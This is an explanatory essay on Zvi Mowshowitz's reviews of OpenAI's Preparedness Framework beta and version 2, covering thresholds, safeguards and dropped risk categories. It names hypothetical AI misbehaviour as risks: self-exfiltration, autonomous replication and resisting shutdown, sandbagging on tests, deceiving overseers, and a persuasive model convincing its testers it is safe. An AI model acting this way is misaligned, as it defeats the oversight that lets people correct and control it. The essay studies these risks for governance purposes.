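# Zvi Mowshowitz's evaluations of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its revisions

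## The Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's reasons for revising it

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its AI models and deciding what it must do about them before it releases a model or trains it further. OpenAI published the first version on 18 December 2023, labelled as a beta, and version 2 on 15 April 2025. It was still applying version 2 in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the framework's highest danger level for the first time. Two weeks earlier, Axios had already reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way.

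Zvi Mowshowitz writes about developments in AI in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He reviewed the framework's beta version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* on 21 December 2023 and version 2 in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* on 2 May 2025.

### How the beta worked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dealt with catastrophic risk, which the company defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm many people, including existential risk. OpenAI sorted these risks into four categories. Cybersecurity covered using a model to break into or disrupt computer systems. The CBRN category covered help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Persuasion covered a model's ability to change what people believe or get them to act on it. Model autonomy covered acting without step-by-step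 instructions, acquiring resources, self-copying and doing AI research.

Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a Low model could help an attacker with little more than translation and data analysis. A Medium model made a human operator much more productive, for instance by halving the time key tasks take. At High, a model with software tools could develop prototype attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carry out an attack from a detailed plan. At Critical, it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devise and execute a new kind of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

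Each model would get two scores in each category. To measure pre-mitigation risk, testers would try to get the most dangerous performance they could from the model without its protections, including from copies they had trained further for the particular misuse. They would then run the same tests with the protections in place to measure post-mitigation risk. Both scores went on a scorecard. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, the model's autonomy score fell from Medium to Low because the unprotected model could complete some online freelance jobs with assistance, while the protected one could complete none.

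OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation risk score was Medium or below in every category, and could develop it further only if every score was High or below. If a model's pre-mitigation score reached High in any category, OpenAI also had to strengthen its security against theft of the model. If it reached Critical, OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that the model would not start tasks at that level of danger unless explicitly told to.

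OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included testing every time effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it) more than doubled. Because the four categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive", the company also promised to keep searching for unknown unknowns, dangers that nobody has yet identified. The sample scorecard had a separate row for them.

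### How version 2 works

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It leaves lesser harms to its other safety work.

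To earn a place among the Tracked Categories, the capability areas that OpenAI measures for every covered release, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI enables a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm as defined above.
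- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator using existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm as soon as it occurs, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the list. Mowshowitz traces the last criterion in particular to Meta.

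Three areas met the criteria, namely biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The last is a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system more capable. Five others became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without binding thresholds. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging is behaving differently in a test than in real use, typically by underperforming. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation covers surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown. Undermining Safeguards covers conduct such as deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in security code. The fifth is Nuclear and Radiological. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

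The revised framework keeps only two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says it dropped Low and Medium because they played no operational part in its work. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one introduces a qualitatively new danger with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.

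OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model must also meet this requirement during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. When OpenAI wrote version 2, it had not worked out which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, so its rule in every Tracked Category was to halt further development until it had.

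Two documents replaced the scorecard. The Capabilities Report starts with the results of automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that reviews test results and safeguards, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as expert attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour or a laboratory study. Scores alone do not determine SAG's decision, because it also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were.

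For a model over a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each to particular safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. They treat malicious users separately from a misaligned model, which might cause harm on its own. Against malicious users, for example, OpenAI can argue that nobody can extract the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones.

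Version 2 also changed when OpenAI tests its models. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report covers, including some AI agents that only OpenAI staff use. If forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, the company will choose a checkpoint during development and test there. Version 2 drops the rule about doublings of effective compute, but its change log, Appendix A, does not list this removal. Mowshowitz correctly warned readers not to rely on the log because it is incomplete.

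### Who decides

The line of authority is almost the same in both versions. Under the beta, a Preparedness team did the technical work and sent a monthly report to SAG, the company's leadership and the board of directors. SAG assessed the evidence and made a recommendation. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designated, made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

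OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical case in which the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting a model. The team now forecasts that cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training, and asks for urgent treatment. SAG and the chief executive accept the forecast, and training stops until mitigations are in place to hold the risk at High or below. The board does not intervene. If OpenAI can find qualified outside auditors, they confirm the result before any development that would raise the model's risk to Critical.

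SAG's role is advisory. OpenAI wrote in both versions that Leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". In version 2, the decision process in Appendix B gives the Preparedness team no separate role, and the board works through its Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand reports. Version 2 dropped the beta's two smaller promises that Leadership would consult the board about appointments to SAG and that the board would receive the relevant documents without having to ask.

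| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Other areas | Search for unknown unknowns | Five Research Categories |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Main records | Scorecard of pre- and post-mitigation risk | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
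| Occasion for tests | Any non-trivial capability change, including each doubling of effective compute | Each covered deployment; some checkpoints during development |
| Condition for release | Post-mitigation risk of Medium or below | Sufficient safeguards for any model at High or above |
| Condition for further development | Post-mitigation risk of High or below | Sufficient safeguards during development for a Critical model |
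| Final decision | OpenAI Leadership; the board may reverse it | OpenAI Leadership; the board may reverse it |

### OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI's main argument for the revision is that its models would soon be too capable to be safe without safeguards. In April 2025 the company held that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. As long as that was true, OpenAI could justify a release mainly by showing that the model's capabilities were low enough. It expected this to change soon, with systems that could do new science and act increasingly on their own. Safety would then depend on safeguards, which a company has to design, test and staff before the dangerous model is ready. That takes coordination well beyond a testing team. Astra's designation less than seventeen months later suggests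 that OpenAI had good reason to plan for this change, at least in cybersecurity.

OpenAI rejected its earlier method of checking whether safeguards work. The beta's post-mitigation score came from re-running the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. The change log calls this a "flawed approach" without explaining the flaw, but the beta contains an example of it. It suggested that restricting a model to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation, yet such a restriction doesn't change the model's capabilities, so a capability test can't detect its effect. Nor can the test detect the effect of monitoring that catches abusers and closes their accounts. Capability tests can also make safeguards look more effective than they are, because a model trained to refuse may score poorly simply by refusing, which reveals little about what a determined attacker could get out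 of it.

The change log therefore also states the principle that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. Under version 2, OpenAI is to choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and a level the safeguard must reach. For refusals, the measure might be how often experts can break them with given resources; for monitoring, how much abuse it detects and how fast human reviewers respond; for identity checks, how many accounts a tester can open without detection. This seems a real improvement in method, but it makes the whole case for releasing a High model depend on how demanding those levels are, and OpenAI presents the safeguards and tests in version 2 as examples, not a fixed list.

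OpenAI also revised the framework to keep up with more frequent model improvements. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied version 2, OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning, in which models work through a problem at length before answering, let it improve models more often and sometimes without a major new training run. Automated tests can keep up with that pace, unlike tests that need weeks of expert labour, and OpenAI said it would keep the expert-led deep dives to verify that the automated tests measure the right things. Improvements without major training runs also weaken the case for scheduling tests by training compute, though OpenAI does not draw that conclusion, and the beta had already called for tests after any non-trivial change in capability.

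OpenAI also said that more developers were now building frontier models, which in its view made it more important to publish its current thinking and contribute to safety work across the industry. It added a clause on what it may do if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker protections. It also cited what the field had learned from more than a year of working with such policies, through new tests, outside consultation and other companies' frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that its pair of reports parallels the Responsible Scaling Policy of its competitor Anthropic.

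These arguments support better safeguards and faster tests, but not a change to the list of tracked risks, which OpenAI justifies with the five criteria. Strict criteria are attractive because they give every entry on the list a definite threat, a way to measure it and a level at which the company must act. OpenAI described the result as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

Fortune (2025) reported that the changes split AI safety and security experts, several of whom commended OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman accepted the company's central point, finding version 2 clearer about how tests and mitigations fit together and more sensibly structured. He also welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the beta had barely addressed. But he wrote that the sections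 on safeguards generally did not specify how much assurance OpenAI needed, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

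## Mowshowitz on the December 2023 beta: a welcome start with thresholds set too high

Mowshowitz thought better of OpenAI after reading the beta. He wrote that it had exceeded his expectations, and he was "very happy" that it existed and that OpenAI had left it open to revision. Most of his complaints were about where OpenAI had set its thresholds, which he compared to haggling over a price. OpenAI had accepted that some capabilities should stop a release or a training run, but he and OpenAI still disagreed, often widely, about which ones. He reread the review before writing about version 2 in 2025 and still stood by "essentially everything" in it.

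### What he approved of

OpenAI had promised to test its models at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published three months earlier, set the interval at a fourfold increase. Mowshowitz preferred the shorter interval, as did SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, in *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. SaferAI pointed to research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Another ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less, and a company that tests at every fourfold increase could miss it. Comparing only the compute intervals makes OpenAI look a little better than it should, because Anthropic had also committed to testing every three months to catch improvements that come after training.

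Mowshowitz also liked the pre-mitigation score because someone could steal the unprotected model. The model might also do harm during training, before it had protections, or deceive its testers about whether the protections had worked. He thought the score also gave some idea of what competitors might soon release, including those who let anyone download their models.

He thought it very good that OpenAI tracked persuasion, which he noted in 2025 was missing from other companies' frameworks. He expected unknown unknowns to be the most important risks, and he called OpenAI's promise to look for them good to say but insufficient on its own. He was inclined to add a category or two for general capability and economic value, since a very useful model pressures people to hand their decisions over to it. Akash (2024), in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, wanted something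 similar, arguing that if a model can develop new biological weapons, its scientific reasoning may be dangerous in general, and removing that one ability does not make it safe. Zach Stein-Perlman disagreed about unknown unknowns, at least in hindsight, writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the category "never made sense" and that OpenAI had ignored it.

Mowshowitz credited both OpenAI and Anthropic with "real and costly commitments". But Anthropic later dropped its commitment to pause in the third version of its policy, as the research organisation GovAI reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

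### Where OpenAI drew the lines

Mowshowitz considered autonomy probably the most important category, and its thresholds alarmed him most. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it met any one of three conditions, and he called each of them a five-alarm fire:

- **The model can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction".** Mowshowitz saw a good chance that such a model could spread without limit. Once it got out, it might already be impossible to stop.
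- **The model can "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security",** meaning that it can copy itself out of its developer's control. OpenAI itself has prevailing security, he observed, so the company would have to worry that the escape had already happened.
- **The model can "conduct AI research fully autonomously",** for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of training. He thought this was likely to be full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, or could easily enable it.

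OpenAI did not really dispute any of this. In the rationale beside the definitions, it wrote that controlling a model that could replicate or escape "would be very difficult", and that fully autonomous research could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement. It also described its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires". Mowshowitz objected that these tripwires would be triggered only once the danger had arrived, when they should be triggered some time before it.

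He also wanted a lower High threshold for autonomy. A model reached that level if it could carry out "open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase" that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI could not release such a model, but it could keep training it and, as Akash read the rules, use it internally. Akash saw a substantial chance that this would speed up research enough to produce an intelligence explosion, and asked OpenAI either to lower the threshold or to explain how it would keep the process under control. Mowshowitz would have halted development at that point, given how little anyone knew about aligning such systems. OpenAI argued in its rationale that a High model had not shown it could orchestrate continual improvement and would still lack computing power and other resources. The first point is a fair distinction, but the second is weak for a model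 working at OpenAI, which can supply the computing power.

In the persuasion category, a model rated Critical could produce content able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest. Mowshowitz thought that no interaction with such a model would be safe, and that even testing it would be a problem because it could convince people that it was not Critical. He would have urged OpenAI to delete it. He found the High level, content as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", too vague to judge, and asked OpenAI to specify how many people a model must persuade, of what, and under which conditions.

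His other complaint about the levels was that High and Critical were often close together. In cybersecurity, he thought a model that met both of the alternative conditions for High would be almost Critical. In biology, High covered helping anyone who had taken an introductory course, while Critical covered helping anyone at all. Mowshowitz doubted this was much of a difference, because he would bet that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of such a course in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook.

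Mowshowitz thought Critical was both too high and too close to High. Read literally, the first cybersecurity condition for Critical, exploits of every severity in "all software projects", is far above High, and he wanted OpenAI to change "all" to a majority or even a substantial percentage. Elsewhere the two levels were close, and since Critical was clearly not too low, he inferred that High was also too high. He illustrated the gap below High with an imagined GPT-5 that lets many people of ordinary technical skill carry out high-value attacks, but only with repeated human help. High required the model to work without human intervention, so OpenAI could have released this one as Medium. He said that releasing it would call for caution, particularly if attackers got it at the same time as the defenders of important systems, but he did not say that it would definitely be wrong.

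In its section on persuasion, OpenAI said that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could make it take almost none. That is a reply to one possible defense of the high thresholds, which is that the world already contains skilled hackers and gifted demagogues and has survived them.

Other readers also thought the thresholds were too high. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework*, first called 18 December "a good day for AI safety" and expected to be happy with the finished version. A day later, before Mowshowitz had published his review, he took back most of the praise. He now feared that a system could quite plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category, which would be a fatal flaw. SaferAI called the High and Critical levels "often substantially too high" and proposed settling the question by estimating how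 likely each capability is to lead to harm, and how much, as the nuclear industry does. Nobody had done this publicly, and both the critics and, by its own account, OpenAI were relying on judgement.

### Stopping before Critical

Besides wanting lower thresholds, Mowshowitz objected to what happened at the threshold. If a company trains a model until it is Critical and then stops, it has already built a Critical model, which is "a dangerous thing to have around at all". He wanted OpenAI to halt whenever further development might plausibly make a model Critical. If a model became Critical by accident, he thought OpenAI should stop at once and consider a standing rule to delete the model and alert the authorities.

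Mowshowitz also objected to letting OpenAI count its mitigations at the Critical level. Under the beta, OpenAI could keep developing a model that scored Critical before mitigation, as long as it scored High or below afterward. His response to this passage began "No no no no no!", and he argued that training itself might not be safe. Refusals added at the end of training can't stop a model from breaking into computers or persuading people during training. He would accept only protections that were in place continuously. Without them, he said, OpenAI must either bring the unprotected model back to a robustly High level, with no substantial risk of reaching Critical again before the next test, or at the very least isolate it and stop enhancing it.

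The beta partly addresses this. OpenAI's rule covered models that had reached Critical or were "forecasted to reach" it, and mitigations had to be ready by the time a model got there. In the company's cybersecurity example, a forecast six months ahead is enough to stop training. Mowshowitz was therefore a little unfair when he summarised the plan as stopping once a model hits Critical, though elsewhere in the review he praised the forecasting clauses, asked for more of them and wanted to know how OpenAI would make the forecasts. SaferAI also praised forecasting as a way to avoid training a dangerous model.

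The rest of the objection stands, as the same example shows. Training resumes once mitigations hold the score at High, even though the underlying model will go on to become Critical, so OpenAI ends up building what Mowshowitz said nobody should build. Staff also happen to find the new prompting method in time. Had they found it a year later, the finished model might have been Critical all along without anyone knowing.

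Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI could always get the "dependable evidence" it wanted that a Critical model would not start dangerous tasks unprompted, and his doubt depended on the kind of danger. He could imagine a model with Critical knowledge of biological weapons that was safe as long as nobody provoked it. He found this much harder to imagine for cybersecurity and autonomy, and he did not see how such evidence could exist for persuasion.

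### A robust 2.0 or a bare 2.9

Mowshowitz thought the whole framework depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit, and he used numbers to explain what he meant. Low is 1, Medium 2, High 3 and Critical 4, with decimals for models in between. OpenAI had published only an invented scorecard, so he offered his own guesses for GPT-4 Turbo, its latest model at the time. He gave it 2.1 for cybersecurity, 1.7 for CBRN (with a question mark), 1.5 for persuasion and 1.8 for autonomy. His highest score, 2.2, was for unknown unknowns, the one category that nobody knows how to test.

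OpenAI's rule allowed the release of a model rated Medium or below after mitigation, without distinguishing a 2.0 from a 2.9. Mowshowitz was content with this if it meant bringing a dangerous model down to a robust 2.0, truly Medium, provided OpenAI repaired parts of the scale. But if it meant a 2.9 that just avoided the threshold, he thought the scale was "way off". Worse still, OpenAI might in effect train the model against its own tests until it passed, which could leave it as dangerous as before in any situation the tests didn't cover.

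He found a hint of the problem in OpenAI's sample scorecard, where mitigations lowered a model's persuasion score from Medium to Low but affected only the political persuasion tests. If the mitigation was to make the model refuse political requests, he wrote, the model could still persuade people for every other purpose. He suggested testing with harmless requests that the model wouldn't refuse. A model that can persuade people to keep a gratitude journal can presumably also persuade them to buy a product.

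Akash made the same point, arguing that much of the framework's value would depend on how strict the mitigations had to be. Akash asked OpenAI to give examples of sufficient mitigations and to say outright if it agreed that training against the tests was not enough. SaferAI warned that repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes could favour models that behave worse in real use than under test. It could also produce a model just below the threshold in every category, which might be more dangerous than a model above a single threshold. The beta did not guard against this second danger, because a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. A model at 2.9 in every category would count as Medium, and OpenAI could release it.

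### What testers cannot find

Even an honest score of 2.9, just short of High, worried Mowshowitz, because no test shows everything a model can do. He was mostly comfortable releasing a model that exactly reached Medium, but "definitely" not one that had merely failed to reach High in internal tests. He argued that no small team, however skilled, can draw out a model's abilities the way the internet will after release, including outside specialists such as the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 before its release. Testers therefore have to assume that other people will get further than they did, and a company has to set its thresholds low enough to allow for that.

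OpenAI had moved towards this by promising to test the "worst known case". But that covers only the methods known at the time of testing, and SaferAI expected people to have better methods than any the testers had tried within a year of a model's release. Stein-Perlman suggested in 2025 that companies add a safety buffer to their results, a cautious estimate of how much more a better test would uncover. He also reported that OpenAI had not kept its promise to test copies of its models trained for a particular misuse.

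## Mowshowitz on the April 2025 revision: dropped risks and reliance on safeguards

Version 2 lacked several things Mowshowitz had praised in the beta, including the persuasion category, the search for unknown unknowns and the promise to test at every doubling of effective compute. He thanked OpenAI for laying out its plans and found "a lot to like", but the new version felt to him "on net like a step backwards". Throughout the review, he disagrees with OpenAI's new policy of preparing only for dangers it can name and measure in advance, and with its expectation that ordinary layered safeguards will be enough for High models and probably for Critical ones.

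### Persuasion

OpenAI justified dropping persuasion partly by pointing to its other work. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and its staff investigate influence operations. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that works on tracing the origin of digital content. It also said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they fail.

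The only requirement Mowshowitz thought persuasion might fail was that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts the reasoning behind this requirement, since people can muddle through a harm they can deal with after it starts. But people whom a model has persuaded may no longer want to deal with the harm. A model at the beta's Critical level could presumably convince its own testers, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was nowhere near that level. He thinks this problem starts well below Critical, and he doesn't believe society could cope with a Critical persuader even if it knew in advance.

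Mowshowitz is right about very strong persuasion. In the beta, OpenAI had called a Critical persuader "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which doesn't sound like a harm that people could easily put right. But OpenAI dropped less than he suggests. The beta's persuasion category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), and both survive in version 2's Research Categories. OpenAI dropped the measurement of how well a model changes people's minds. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman said the removal "seems right" because manipulation and deception worried him somewhat, but changing people's views, which OpenAI had focused on, worried him less.

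Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, gathered other reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said it ignored people for whom persuasion is especially dangerous, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the decision. He said it was reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service because it is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than risks such as help with a chemical attack. That is probably the best argument for OpenAI's choice, but it would also justify making persuasion a Research Category, as OpenAI did with other risks it could not yet measure properly. Mowshowitz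 complained that OpenAI had not even put persuasion in that category.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability and estimates the probability and severity of harm for every other risk on the list, but does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

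OpenAI thus accepts, at least for legal purposes, that manipulation belongs on a list of foreseeable and severe risks. It does not concede that persuasion should have stayed in the Preparedness Framework, which has a much higher threshold for harm. The legal document covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while version 2 starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Post-release monitoring does not answer Mowshowitz's objection either. It may catch a propaganda campaign run through many accounts, but it comes too late if a model has already persuaded its testers to release it.

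### Autonomy and self-replication

OpenAI split the beta's autonomy category. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category, arguing that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities is a distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication Research Categories because their threat models (accounts of how a capability leads to harm) were "not yet sufficiently mature".

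Mowshowitz agreed that these are distinct threats but thought the claim about maturity was "very clearly not true". He cited a report, published the week he was writing, on RepliBench, a new benchmark, which he took to show that models were close to replicating on their own. He also argued that needing more research doesn't make a risk go away. Until OpenAI can measure the risk, he wants the company to judge it qualitatively and treat any suspected High or Critical capability as at least High. Heproposed draft thresholds for replication, under which a model would be High if it could survive and replicate profitably with the steps listed for it, and Critical, in wording kept from the beta, if it could do so without that list.

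RepliBench doesn't settle the matter, because a model's ability to copy itself does not show how thousands of people would be harmed. But Mowshowitz's broader argument doesn't depend on the benchmark. OpenAI lists converting replication into a Tracked Category as a "potential response", so it would write the thresholds only after becoming more worried. The *Frontier Governance Framework* suggests that OpenAI could have written them earlier. It defines three tiers for loss of control, and in the highest a model can evade monitoring and gain resources "against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement, but Mowshowitz had asked for roughly this kind of provisional threshold.

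Mowshowitz was content for OpenAI to make nuclear and radiological risks a Research Category. OpenAI said that nobody can fully study these risks without classified information, and that a bomb-maker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. He considers biology by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats and thought OpenAI was right to prioritise.

### Unknown unknowns and the lower levels

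OpenAI gave no reason for dropping unknown unknowns. Under Version 2, OpenAI is to review the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns "significant new information". Mowshowitz called this completely different from the earlier approach, in which unknown unknowns counted as a threat before anyone had identified them.

Under both the beta and the revision, OpenAI planned to look for new dangers by following research and monitoring misuse, and to add a category once it found one. But the beta explicitly assigned this search to the Preparedness team and included a scorecard row for the results. The revision dropped both, leaving OpenAI with no obvious place to record that a model seems dangerous in a way nobody can yet specify.

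Mowshowitz half agreed with OpenAI's removal of the Low and Medium levels. Every model was at least Low, everyone accepted the release of Medium models, and by 2025 any decent model would be Medium. But the scale had let him score GPT-4 Turbo and ask how dangerous Medium was, and he was "sad to see this go". Removing the levels changed no decision, since the boundary below High stayed where it was, but a model just short of High now gets the same label as a harmless one. OpenAI later restored a little of the scale in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a tier for cyber and biological risks below the top two, which closely follow High and Critical.

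### The new thresholds

Mowshowitz approved of the new biological and chemical thresholds ("Sold!"). In 2023 he had complained that the beta's High and Critical levels contained pairs of nearly identical conditions, such as helping an expert create a novel threat and helping an expert create a highly dangerous one. OpenAI kept one condition from each pair. He described the thresholds as strengthened, but they are clearer, not stricter in every case, because a model that helps an expert create a weak novel threat no longer counts as High on that ground alone. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, OpenAI also does not say whether a High model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

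Mowshowitz called the cybersecurity thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged", overlooking a change he had asked for. The Critical threshold no longer requires exploits in all software, only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI used almost the same words in 2026 to explain why Astra was Critical. Stein-Perlman still thought the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. He worried more about the High threshold, which depends on a model "automating" attacks, because a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything.

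The main dispute is over self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Mowshowitz found this frightening when put so plainly, and asked why the baseline was 2024. He thought OpenAI's models were already very close to the threshold if measured from 2021. His question is a good one, since OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biology. Stein-Perlman disagreed about the level, writing that the High threshold was not too high and that models below it "aren't scary in this category".

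A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is to be a superhuman research scientist. The second, a lagging indicator, is to cause a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models.

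At four weeks per generation, three new generations would arrive in the three months before the lagging indicator registers. Mowshowitz expected at least four, because each new model can speed up work on the next. If each generation took a fifth less time than the one before, for instance, four would take 11.8 weeks (4 + 3.2 + 2.6 + 2.0), which is within the roughly 13 weeks in three months. He imagined GPT-6 starting the process and OpenAI noticing at GPT-9 or GPT-10.

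Those names exaggerate the effect, because GPT-3 to GPT-4 took much longer than o1 to o3, and a fifth of the time from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is months rather than weeks. Still, three months at five times the 2024 pace does amount to fifteen months of progress, and OpenAI would not yet have classed the system that made it as Critical on this measure. Mowshowitz had heard that the lagging indicator is only a secondary backstop. If so, the Critical classification depends on recognising a superhuman research scientist. That threshold is well above fully autonomous research, which counted as Critical in the beta and which he had already called a five-alarm fire.

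### Changes missing from the log

Mowshowitz warned that the change log was incomplete, but his review of version 2 doesn't mention one change the log left out, the removal of the rule on testing at every doubling of compute. He had praised that rule in 2023. Its removal matters to his own argument because a company that wants to stop before a model becomes Critical has to test it during training. OpenAI now promises to do that only when it foresees a severe risk.

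Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that version 2 also drops the promise to test copies of a model that have been trained for a particular misuse. It mentions such training only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. Adler wrote, as Goldman and Kahn reported, that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," though he was happy overall to see an update. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was concerned about the direction and said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on those risks.

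### Can safeguards make a dangerous model safe to release?

Mowshowitz appears to contradict himself about the new release rule, which he calls "a rather large retreat on the commitments" and soon afterwards "not a functional change".

The revision hardly changes which models OpenAI may release, because the beta already let it release a model rated High once mitigations had lowered the score to Medium. Goldman and Kahn's statement that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk was true only of the score after mitigation.

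The standard of proof did change. The protected model used to need a Medium score, while now its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI does not say how much is sufficient. Mowshowitz had also hoped that having to write down a plan would make OpenAI realise that current mitigations were inadequate and that it would have to remove the dangerous capability itself. OpenAI wrote the plan but did not conclude this. His two statements are therefore compatible if the permission stayed the same while the standard of proof became looser. "Rather large" still seems too strong, because the old standard relied on a poor test. Stein-Perlman, who called the beta's approach to misuse "deeply confused", thought the new routes to preventing misuse were valid in principle.

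OpenAI's plan is defence in depth, which means using several imperfect protections so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Mowshowitz agreed that refusals, monitoring and identity checks would make misuse much harder. But he said nobody knows how to make them robust, and that they probably only delay biological threats. He doubted they could bring a model down from High to Medium unless it was barely High.

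If three protections each miss one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand gets through when their failures are unrelated, but one in ten gets through when the same trick defeats all three. Mowshowitz's deeper worry is an opponent that finds such tricks. He accepts that OpenAI's method of matching safeguards to listed dangers can work for models whose behavior humans can anticipate, but he argues that a list of anticipated dangers is not enough against something smarter than its overseers.

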